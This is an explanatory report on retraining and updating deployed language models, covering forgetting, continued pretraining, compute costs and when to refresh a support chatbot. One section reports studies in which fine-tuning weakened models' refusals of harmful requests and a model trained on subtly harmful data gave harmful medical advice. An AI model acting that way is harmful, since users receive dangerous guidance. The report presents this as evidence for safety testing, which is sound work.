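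Before treating a lower score or a larger distance as damage, the operator therefore has to go through the old test set and the reference prompts and remove any question whose answer has changed. The remaining questions should show whether the update harmed answers that were still right. Successive months of support requests also overlap more than finance and arithmetic do, so a support model may forget a different amount than the models in these experiments did.

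### Penalising distance during training

KL divergence can also be part of the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_0 \,\|\, q_\theta\big),$$

where $q_0$ is the frozen base model, $q_\theta$ is the model in training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the model stays at the base distribution and learns nothing that conflicts with it.

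If the penalty applies to the same prompts as the new data, the best distribution after each prompt is

$$q(y) = \frac{p_t(y) + \lambda\, q_0(y)}{1+\lambda},$$

which is the arithmetic mixture from the telecom chatbot again, now stored in the weights. With true odds of 0.2 and 0.8 and a base model at 0.9 and 0.1, a weight of 0.1 gives 5G a probability of 74%, and a weight of 10 gives it 16%. Above 0.75, the model goes on recommending 4G however long it trains.

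The penalty reduces performance on the new task much less if it applies only to text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Fu, Katevas and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?*, trained small models to answer a search query with a document's code, made of tokens new to the model. Without a penalty, the perplexity of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text rose from 32 to 6,956 within 25 updates. They then had the model continue ordinary prompts during training and penalised its distance from the base model on those continuations. Recall in the table is the share of queries for which the right document was among the top ten.

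| Penalty weight | Recall | KL from base model on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.9% | 8.10 | 53,967 |
| 0.1 | 66.2% | 1.44 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 65.4% | 1.47 | 80 |
| 1.0 | 63.5% | 1.52 | 88 |
| 1.5 | 62.6% | 1.53 | 89 |

Even the smallest weight removed most of the damage, and larger ones lowered recall without bringing the model any closer to its base. The differences among the nonzero weights are small and probably come from single runs, so their ranking may be noise. No very large weight was tested. The nearest evidence on excessive strictness is from another method Fu and colleagues tested, which averages the model's weights with the original ones whenever too many have changed sign. At its strictest setting, the distance from the base fell to 0.27 nats and recall fell to 19.8%.

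These results come from a favourable case, because the document codes and ordinary words are separate tokens and the two parts of the objective rarely conflict. A new plan name, however, competes directly with the old one, so the phone company would have to keep questions about current plans out of the prompts used for the penalty.

### Which updates forget least

LoRA has a reputation for limiting forgetting, and in some tests it does. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks when all its weights were trained in sequence, and 0.6 points with LoRA. But full fine-tuning had the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so an operator who compared the two on forgetting alone would have chosen the less accurate model.

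LoRA's advantage also varies with the task. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning caused similar amounts of forgetting in translation, perhaps because the base models could already translate and needed to change less. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reviews evidence that LoRA often forgets less, but not always, and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting when changes to the weights that mattered most for older abilities were penalised. Gemma's 8-nat shift happened with LoRA, so a small update to the weights can still change the output a lot.

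In *RL's Razor*, models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from another source, while RL has the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. With RL, Qwen 2.5 3B improved on maths, science and tool use and kept nearly all of its scores on older benchmarks. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached the same level on the new tasks only with substantial losses on the old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the difference to RL's use of the model's own output, which keeps each training step close to what the model already does.

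That strength also makes RL poorly suited to teaching new facts. RL can reward an answer only after the model has produced it, and a model will almost never generate the name of a plan launched last week. RL also requires a way to score answers automatically, which many support teams don't have.

*Self-distillation* is meant to give the same benefit using example answers. In the version by Shenfeld and colleagues, the "student" is the model with only the question in its prompt, and the "teacher" is the same model with an expert's answer added. The student writes a reply, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. On a tool-use task, the teacher was 0.68 nats from the base model, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way learned three skills in sequence and kept the earlier ones, while with ordinary fine-tuning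 it lost each skill when trained on the next.

The method could also teach new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters of 2025, the self-distilled model gave fully correct answers 89% of the time, against 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. The untuned model scored 91% when it had the right article in its prompt, so retrieval was at least as good. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in the prompt. At 3 billion parameters, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so it would probably not have helped models as small as Gemma 1B.

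Later evidence is less encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced a related method, SDPO, whose teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. After training on programming, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, the RL method used in *RL's Razor*. But when Wang and colleagues trained models on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn, GRPO had the better balance. SDPO scored 56.4% on maths straight after maths training, compared with GRPO's 44.7%, but ended the sequence at 34.4%, close to its starting score of 32.7%. Its tool-use score was 48.9% before any training and 9.9% at the end. GRPO finished above the base model in every category.

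In another SDPO run, the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, and the model's performance collapsed to nearly zero after the third task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which the student's quirks enter the teacher and training then reinforces them at every token. SDPO and the method by Shenfeld and colleagues use different teachers, so the collapse doesn't refute the earlier three-skill result. But a test on one new task is poor evidence of how a model will perform after its fourth update in a row.

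Wang and colleagues describe a partial repair that takes little computation. They took the model trained on maths with SDPO and kept only half of the change in its weights, restricted to the 16 strongest directions in each matrix. Its score on a hard maths test fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, still far above its starting score, and its score on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, compared with 81.6% originally.

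### Invented facts and weaker refusals

Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at recalling familiar ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it could already recall and facts it could not. Accuracy on familiar facts held out of training peaked at 93% in the first two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained no unfamiliar facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

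An update made up entirely of new plan names may be especially risky. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that errors depended more on how unfamiliar one type of knowledge was than on the overall share of new facts. The model's attention to the key names in a question fell, and it relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of familiar material late in training largely restored that attention and reduced the errors.

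Fine-tuning on harmless data may also weaken a model's refusals. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. Afterwards, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen's fell by 31 points with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it fell by 9 points, which was within the noise.

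The evidence for Llama is weak. Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests and had not planned this comparison, and the test reliably detects only changes of about 20 points or more. A second scorer, which graded replies from 1 to 7, rated the tuned Llama's replies as slightly safer than before, so the model may have complied more often but less harmfully. The general effect is better supported. A 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which Kaplan cites, also found that fine-tuning on benign data weakened safety training. Kaplan's models had only one round of fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows with each update.

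Results from the same study are a reason to check safety with reasoning off. When three-quarters of the medical answers in the training data were subtly harmful, Qwen with reasoning on behaved like the model trained on correct answers, but with reasoning off it gave harmful advice on 42% of new medical questions. An operator who tests only the default setting could miss this problem and later expose users to it by turning reasoning off to save money.

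## Retraining from scratch or continuing on new web text

Fine-tuning a support model on new transcripts updates its information about the company and little else. Its information about the rest of the world comes from pretraining text, which stops at the knowledge cutoff. The pretraining text of a 2023 base model contains nothing about a phone released in 2025, but customers will ask how to set one up. This gap widens every year, as the yearly matrices of web text showed.

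The operator can renew the base model by switching to a newer one pretrained from scratch or by *continued pretraining*, which resumes next-token training of the existing model on recent general text. Both change the base weights, so the operator has to repeat the fine-tuning.

### Moving the fine-tuning to a new base

Companies that rent a model may not get to choose when they retrain. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, three months after the announcement, and from January 6 even active customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-service platform. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will then have to move its training data elsewhere or do without fine-tuning. Microsoft gives customers more time, keeping fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 running for a year after it stops training on that base, according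 to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much accuracy is lost when the base model changes and nobody repeats the fine-tuning. The researchers trained LoRA adapters to tag films the way each of 19 users would. When they moved from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, the old adapters didn't fit the new layers. Replacing them with an adapter trained only on public examples lowered accuracy by 15.4 points on the smaller model and 12.1 on the larger. In a milder update that kept the architecture, the old adapter still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and the model got 23% of the answers it had previously got right wrong. Retraining on each user's labelled history more than made up the loss.

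For users whose labels no longer exist, Chen and colleagues had the old model label the stored film descriptions and trained the new model to match its probabilities. The new model scored within 1.7 points of one retrained with real labels. The method suits users whose tastes haven't changed, but under real drift it would fail as self-labelling does, by teaching the new model outdated answers.

A cheaper idea is to reuse the weight change itself, much as Nylund and colleagues did with time vectors. If $m_s$ is the old base, $m_s'$ its fine-tuned version and $m_t$ the new base, then

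$$m_t' \approx m_t + (m_s' - m_s).$$

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the weight change from instruction-tuning Llama 3.0 and added it to the untuned Llama 3.1. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, compared with 86.5% for Meta's own tuned version. Those two releases are closely related, and the method can fail when the models are further apart. In another model, OLMo 2, adding the weight change from fine-tuning an early checkpoint to the final checkpoint lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 19.6%. The change from a neighbouring checkpoint raised it to 77.1%, slightly above fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly. An operator can try the addition in minutes, but needs a test set to find out whether it helps.

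### A decade of monthly crawls

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) asked whether continued pretraining can replace retraining over many years. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 114 monthly Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024, one at a time. The model first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013. Under the larger of two budgets, it then trained on 330 billion more, split equally among the other 113 releases, for a total of 440 billion.

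The comparison models were seven models trained from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart. Each was trained on an equal number of tokens from every release up to its cutoff. At any point, the most recent of the seven represented the model that an operator who retrains every two years would be using.

They tried three ways to limit forgetting:

- **Smaller steps.** The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The best monthly peak was a thirtieth of the rate in the original pretraining. A stricter schedule also lowered the peak from one month to the next.
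- **Replay.** Part of each month's tokens came from earlier months. In one version the share was always half. In another, every month so far got an equal share, so that by the hundredth release only 1% of the tokens were new.
- **Penalties.** One was a KL penalty for moving away from the previous month's outputs. The other discouraged changes to weights that mattered most for older months.

The measure was *regret*, a model's loss on a month's text minus the loss of the scratch model trained in July 2024. A regret of 0.08 means perplexity is about 8% higher. The table gives average regret for the larger budget, and lower is better.

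| Method | Older months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, falling peak rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| KL penalty | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Penalty on important weights | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half old text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half old text, falling peak rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
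| Seven models from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training on new text alone gave the best fit to the current month but caused the most forgetting. Replay, which mixes old text into the training data, was the only method that removed most of that forgetting. The KL penalty had no visible effect at the chosen weight, and larger weights made all the results worse. Training on half old text with a falling peak learning rate nearly matched the models retrained from scratch on older months and did better on current and later months. The models retrained from scratch are at a disadvantage on current and later months because the newest of them is two years old just before each retraining.

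#### Where the saving comes from

Li and colleagues report that retraining from scratch took 2.6 times as much computation as this recipe. The seven models trained from scratch used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, about 2.6 times the recipe's 440 billion.

However, each scratch model took relatively little training on its own, between 110 and 220 billion tokens. The last one used half as many tokens as the continued models, which used 220 billion each in total, and it did better than they did on general web text. An operator who needs a current model only once is therefore better off with one trained from scratch, preferably by somebody else.

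Continued training saves tokens by avoiding repeated retraining, so the saving depends on how often the model would otherwise be retrained from scratch. Training a new model from scratch for every release would take about 19 trillion tokens under the same rule, 43 times the number used by the continued model. Training from scratch only at the start and the end would take 330 billion tokens, less than the continued model used.

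The models trained from scratch also scored slightly higher on general ability. On 22 standard tasks, the final one averaged 50.6%, compared with 50.1% for the version trained on half old text and 49.3% for the version with the falling peak learning rate.

#### Subjects on which replay does harm

The right amount of old text depends on how fast a subject changes. Li and colleagues also tested the models on time-stamped questions and answers from Stack Exchange and on the documentation for the programming libraries NumPy and PyTorch. The table shows regret on the test period closest to each model's latest training text.

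| Test text | New text only | Half old text | Equal share for every month | Models from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

Replay improved results on maths and NumPy but worsened them on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. Nothing crawled before PyTorch's release in 2016 can mention it, so giving every month an equal share of the training data uses much of that data on text that can't help with PyTorch. Perplexity on PyTorch's documentation ended up about 13% above the reference. NumPy is much older, and the early crawls covered it best. A model trained only on new text improved on NumPy until about 2016 and then got worse.

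Models that continue training on new web text seem to retain facts better than they retain old text in general. Models trained without replay stayed competitive when scored only on the proper nouns in Wikipedia passages that had not changed between snapshots. Their scores often peaked years after the matching crawl, probably because later pages repeat the same facts. Some of what the models forgot about old crawls may therefore have been formatting and style.

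### Six open models after their cutoffs

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) started from six released models rather than a model trained on 110 billion tokens of 2013 web text, which no one deploys. The six were two sizes of OLMo 2, three Llama models and Gemma 3 1B. They continued pretraining each model on FineWeb-Edu text crawled after its cutoff, from March 2024 to June 2025 for most of them. The main training set was the 6 billion tokens that a quality filter rated highest.

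The test questions came from Daily Oracle, a benchmark of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. For most of the models, about 25,000 questions concerned events before the cutoff and nearly 10,000 concerned events after it. The table shows the change in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), averaged over the possible answers and then over the two formats.

| Model | Original pretraining tokens | Change, news after cutoff | Change, news before cutoff |
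|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 trillion | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Five of the six models improved on recent news, and none lost more than 0.01 on older news. Each model's average over 13 standard tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of its base model's, although OLMo 2 lost about six points on one commonsense test.

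Öncel and colleagues suggest that models already trained on a lot of text for their size have less room to improve. The pattern fits five of the six models, but with so few models it isn't statistically significant. They also report each model's results at its best learning rate, which may overstate the gains.

It is less certain that the models learned the news. A further test used questions from pages published after the last training text, so no training page could have reported the answers. The average gain was still 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the main post-cutoff questions. Most of the improvement may therefore come from something more general, such as handling this type of question better or knowing the background to current events. However, the updated models' lead over their bases grew as the questions became more recent, which is some evidence that they did learn the news.

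#### How much text and which settings

Training on more text barely improved scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma scored the same with a broader set of 40 billion tokens as with the selected 6 billion, and OLMo 2 1B's score rose by only another 0.02. Seven passes over the smaller set made almost no difference to Gemma's scores. Öncel and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but they didn't test 6 billion tokens picked at random from the broader set, which might have worked just as well. In the two models they tracked during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run.

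LoRA matched full training on recent news when the adapter's rank was at least 128; Paula and colleagues used a rank of eight in their experiments. LoRA saved memory but did not save time.

A deployed chatbot has also been through instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests, and preference tuning, which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. Both must come after continued pretraining, so an operator who starts from a raw base model has to repeat them at every update. Öncel and colleagues ran the same tuning on two models with and without the update. After instruction tuning, OLMo 2 7B averaged 51.5% accuracy on the post-cutoff questions with the update and 48% without it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.5% without it and between 46.5% and 51% with it, depending on the learning rate and the training set. By F1, only one of its three updated versions clearly improved. Preference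 tuning seemed to help the updated OLMo 2 and slightly hurt the updated Llama, but it changed their accuracies by a point or less, which could be noise. It raised the accuracy of Llama without the update by three points to 48.5%, above two of the three updated versions.

#### Answers gained and answers lost

An unchanged average can hide a large turnover. Öncel and colleagues counted *acquisition*, the share of all questions that went from wrong to right, and *forgetting*, the share that went from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is exactly the difference:

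$$\text{net gain} = \text{acquisition} - \text{forgetting}.$$

The OLMo 2 1B base model correctly answers about 550 of 1,000 true-or-false questions about news from before its cutoff. The update corrects 200 wrong answers but makes 123 right answers wrong, leaving 627 right. Accuracy rises by nearly eight points, yet the model loses more than a fifth of its original right answers. In a support assistant, this would mean giving some customers wrong help with questions it had answered correctly a month earlier.

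Some of this turnover is due to chance rather than lost knowledge. Guessing twice at random on two-choice questions would turn a quarter of the answers from wrong to right and another quarter from right to wrong. The base model was only five points above chance, so many of the 550 were probably lucky guesses. Comparing two updates on the same text with different random seeds would show how many answers change by chance, but the paper doesn't report this number.

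Across 191 comparisons, covering different models, learning rates and training sets, the two rates rose together. The fitted line was

$$\text{forgetting} = 0.60 \times \text{acquisition} + 0.025.$$

An update on this line gains as many correct answers as it loses when it corrects about 6% of all questions. Below that, it loses more than it gains. About four-fifths of the runs gained more than they lost. Higher learning rates increased both correction and forgetting, but forgetting caught up at the highest learning rates, so intermediate ones gave the best balance.

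### Why the two studies disagree about forgetting

Öncel and colleagues attribute the absence of net forgetting to the crawler. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in each release were new. The rest were pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and FineWeb-Edu removes duplicates only within a release. Much of the "new" training text was therefore old and acted as unplanned replay.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the TiC-LM releases also contain pages that were crawled more than once. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, so repeats across months remained, yet their models still forgot a great deal unless training deliberately replayed older data.

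The size of the update probably matters more. Six billion tokens are at most 0.3% of the earlier training data of any of the six released models. In TiC-LM, the monthly updates added up to three times the original training, spread over eleven years in which the web changed. Forgetting built up gradually there. Training on new text alone left an average regret on older months of only 0.002 during the first ten updates, but 0.072 over the whole period under the smaller budget used for this comparison.

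The studies also used different measures: loss on old web pages reflects outdated layouts and phrasing as well as facts, while the news questions test only facts. In TiC-LM's Wikipedia results, models retained unchanged facts without replay, which agrees fairly well with the six-model study.

In the one small test of repeated updates on a released model, Öncel and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on three half-years of text in turn. Its F1 on pre-cutoff news was 0.536 at the start and 0.535 at the end, and on the latest half-year it matched a model trained on everything at once. Three rounds are too few to show how a model would perform in the fifth year of monthly updates.

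### Training on a company's own text

A phone company's transcripts don't include new copies of the web pages that the base model learned from. If the company continues pretraining on them, it should expect the model's general ability to fall unless it adds some general text.

The nearest evidence is *Replay on Demand* (2026), in which Thede, Chen and colleagues continued pretraining several models on legal text and on German. When trained on legal text with a fixed 10% share of replay, NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron still lost 6.7 points on general tasks. More replay reduced forgetting but also slowed learning of the new domain.

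Their own method lets old and new texts compete for places in each training batch. Every candidate text $x$ gets a score,

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $\ell_{\text{now}}$ is the current model's loss and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of a reference model. For an old text, the reference is the model before the update, so the score is the amount forgotten. For a new text, it is a model that has already specialised in the domain, so the score is the amount still to learn. The texts with the highest scores go into the batch. At the start every old text scores zero and training uses new text only. Replay enters as forgetting appears, and goes mostly to the subjects that suffer most.

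On legal text, this reduced the loss on general tasks to 4.9 points while the model learned the domain equally well. On German, about a quarter of the training text ended up as replay. The method requires training the specialised reference model first and then scoring twice as many texts as the batch needs, so a fixed share of replay is simpler for a single update.

Most companies don't have their base model's pretraining data, but substitutes seem to work. Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as replay for Qwen3.5, whose own data are not public, and still greatly reduced forgetting. The advantage over fixed replay was smaller on general tasks than on loss, however. *Forgetting in Language Models (2026)* replaces pretraining text with samples that the model generates. Replay may also help with the new domain. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026)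 found that mixing in generic web text made small models learn up to 1.87 times as efficiently from scarce target data, and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

Replaying the company's own old transcripts needs more care. New transcripts already repeat the common procedures that haven't changed, much as later web crawls repeat old pages. Rare procedures may not come up for months, so replaying old examples of those should help. Replaying last year's activation requests would be a worse version of the PyTorch mistake, because they would teach the model the withdrawn plan as well as take up space in the training data.

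### What the computation comes to

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six in all.

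A current data-centre GPU can sustain about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. In the TiC-LM runs, training a model with 3 billion weights on 330 billion tokens took 4,500 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, which works out at a similar rate of $3.7 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per GPU.

For a model with 7 billion weights, the fine-tuning of a support assistant on 20 million tokens takes

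$$\frac{6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^7)}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2{,}100 \text{ seconds},$$

or 35 minutes. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

| Update of a 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens | GPU-hours | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on transcripts | 20 million | 0.6 | 4 minutes |
| Continued pretraining on selected web text | 6 billion | 175 | 22 hours |
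| Pretraining from scratch | 4.2 trillion | about 120,000 | 21 months |

Continued pretraining takes 300 times as much computation as the fine-tuning, and pretraining from scratch takes 700 times as much as continued pretraining. Pretraining from scratch is therefore too expensive for nearly every company, but fine-tuning is not. Continued pretraining takes about a day on one eight-GPU server, or two days if half of the text is replay and the amount of new text stays the same. These figures exclude failed runs, trials of different settings, and costs such as labelling and testing.

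Even when each retraining job is short, a provider with many fine-tuned models needs a lot of compute to update them all. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 LoRA adapters at four GPU-hours each, or 8,000 GPU-hours every time the base model changes. Its method starts each new adapter from a weighted mix of the old adapter and the change in the base model, keeps it close to that starting point at first, and then relaxes the constraint. The method reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives tested. At the maximum speedup, the 8,000 GPU-hours would fall to about 900.

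## Deciding when retraining is worth its cost

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 35 minutes on one GPU, so the phone company could afford the computing for a new model every night. Whether it needs one depends on how much damage the old model does and what the rest of the work costs. Most teams go by habit instead, retraining every night, when a dashboard alarm goes off, or when somebody notices a problem.

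Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared retraining policies in 3,933 simulated runs. In each run, a small linear classifier made predictions on a stream of cases and received the right answer immediately after each one. A budget allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. The periodic policy spaced them evenly. The error-threshold policy retrained when the average error over the last 200 predictions passed a limit. A third policy used ADWIN, a statistical test that compares older and newer errors and signals a change when they differ by more than chance would explain. In the control runs, the model was never retrained.

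The synthetic streams had 10,000 cases, and the rule that determined the right answer changed halfway through. It changed all at once, gradually over 1,000 cases, or back and forth every 1,000 cases. Of the two other datasets, one contained real network traffic, labelled benign or malicious, and the other contained real loans, repaid or defaulted. Dasari added artificial drift to these too, so they only partly test natural change. The table shows accuracy after the drift began, averaged over all drift patterns, budgets and delays.

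| Data and type of model | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, frozen between retrainings | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network traffic, frozen between retrainings | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loans, frozen between retrainings | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |
| Synthetic, updated after every case | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
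| Network traffic, updated after every case | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Loans, updated after every case | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

With a frozen model, a fixed calendar schedule did best on all three datasets. On the synthetic data, it beat the error threshold by 8.6 points under abrupt drift and 9.8 under gradual drift, and it beat ADWIN by 9.0 and 16.0 points, respectively. Under recurring drift, the error threshold beat the calendar schedule by 4.1 points, but that difference could be due to chance.

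The ADWIN alarm triggered too rarely, using only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. The error-threshold alarm used most of its budget on false alarms before the drift began, because its 27% limit was too close to the normal error rate of 23.8%. Over 200 predictions, chance alone moves the average error by about 3 points in either direction, so roughly one window in seven would cross the limit without any drift.

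The experiment's design also favored scheduled retraining. The drift came at the midpoint, when about half of the scheduled retrainings still remained, while early false alarms used up the fixed budget and left nothing for later. A real team would probably raise the alarm threshold after the third false alarm. Dasari's results are therefore better evidence against badly tuned alarms than against alarms in general.

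The effect is larger in the lower half of the table, where the classifier took a small training step after every case. None of the 54 comparisons between policies there showed a difference of practical importance, and never retraining worked as well as any other policy. A language model may behave differently. A linear classifier with ten inputs has little to forget, whereas the small language models fine-tuned on one task after another lost much of what they had learned. Chatbots also rarely get immediate feedback on whether a reply was right.

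### While the old model still serves

A new model takes time to train and release, and in Dasari's simulation the old model kept making predictions until the new one was ready. This delay ranged from 11 to 520 cases in the main runs, and no other retraining could start during it. With a budget of 20 retrainings planned 500 cases apart and a delay of 520, every other retraining was skipped, so only about 10 took place. The interval between retrainings has to be longer than the delay to avoid this.

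Going from the shortest delay to the longest lowered the calendar policy's accuracy by less than a point under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift it fell by 4.9 points, because each new model arrived when the pattern it had learned was already half over. The error-threshold policy instead became more accurate with delay, rising from 49.3% to 71.7% under abrupt drift. At the shortest delay, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the drift and never after. The longest delay blocked many of the false alarms, which left an average of 4.2 retrainings for after the drift, when they were needed.

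Most of the delay in updating a language model probably comes from testing rather than training. If the phone company trains in 35 minutes and then tests for three weeks, the newest transcripts in the training data are three weeks old at release. After a sudden tariff change, the old model would give wrong answers for those three weeks unless someone put the current catalogue into its prompt.

A company that sets its own tariffs knows the date of a change months ahead, so it can write the new training examples, test the new model and release it that day. A detector that relies on errors can't do as well, because it responds only after the model has made some. Planning ahead works only for drift that the company causes or can foresee, such as an amended law with a published start date.

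### What a refresh costs besides compute

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) lists compute, validation, governance and disruption to users as the costs of retraining too early. Evidence on the size of these costs is scattered, and some have no figures.

Labeling data can cost far more than training on it. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated that paying people to write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. No operator would rewrite a pretraining set for a refresh, so the ratio doesn't apply directly, but the data probably still costs more than the training. If an expert needs two minutes to check a transcript, checking 4,000 takes 133 hours, while the training run takes less than an hour.

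Every new version also needs testing. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that sends each programming problem to the most suitable of several models, so someone has to retest each model whenever its provider updates it. To save money, the system tests a new version only on problems that the old version failed, which cut the output tokens needed by 77% to 89%. This shortcut assumes that the new version still solves everything the old one did, which is often false. When Öncel and colleagues updated OLMo 2 1B, it lost more than a fifth of its right answers on older news, and this kind of test would have missed all of those losses. The testing tools can change too. Companies that kept their tests on OpenAI's Evals platform had to move them in 2026 because OpenAI scheduled the platform's shutdown for November 30, according to its *Deprecations*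 page.

Retraining a model in a regulated product may require the regulator's approval. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* warns that a significant shift in a model's behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a plan of future changes in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found such a plan for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Some of the other manufacturers may never have meant to update their models, so the figure doesn't show how many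 updates the approval process prevents.

Users can object to a new model even if it scores better. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they preferred it and needed more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. OpenAI does not say how much this cost, but it had to keep an extra model running for months.

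Privacy rules limit what a company may train on. The framework for regulated software counts it as a risk when logs hold sensitive prompts beyond the authorised period or a company uses data in ways that conflict with users' consent. If the phone company has to delete transcripts after 30 days and retrains every ten weeks, more than half of the transcripts since the last refresh will be gone by then, including any examples of rare procedures it wanted to replay. To keep such examples, it would have to select and anonymise them every month, which is another drawback of retraining infrequently.

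All of these costs multiply when each customer has its own model. Microsoft mentions hundreds of customers with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In the previous section's example of a provider with 2,000 adapters, spending an hour checking each adapter would take one person about a year.

### How often to retrain if damage grows steadily

Suppose the phone company's model does no damage in the week of its release, and the weekly damage then grows by $a$ dollars every week as more of what it learned goes out of date. After $\tau$ weeks the damage adds up to $a\tau^2/2$. If a refresh costs $C$ and the company refreshes every $\tau$ weeks, its average cost per week is

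$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{a\tau}{2}.$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{a}}.$$

With $C$ = \$5,000 and $a$ = \$100, the best interval is 10 weeks. The company then spends \$500 a week on refreshes and loses \$500 a week to stale answers. The estimate can be rough, because refreshing twice as often or half as often raises the total only from \$1,000 to \$1,250 a week.

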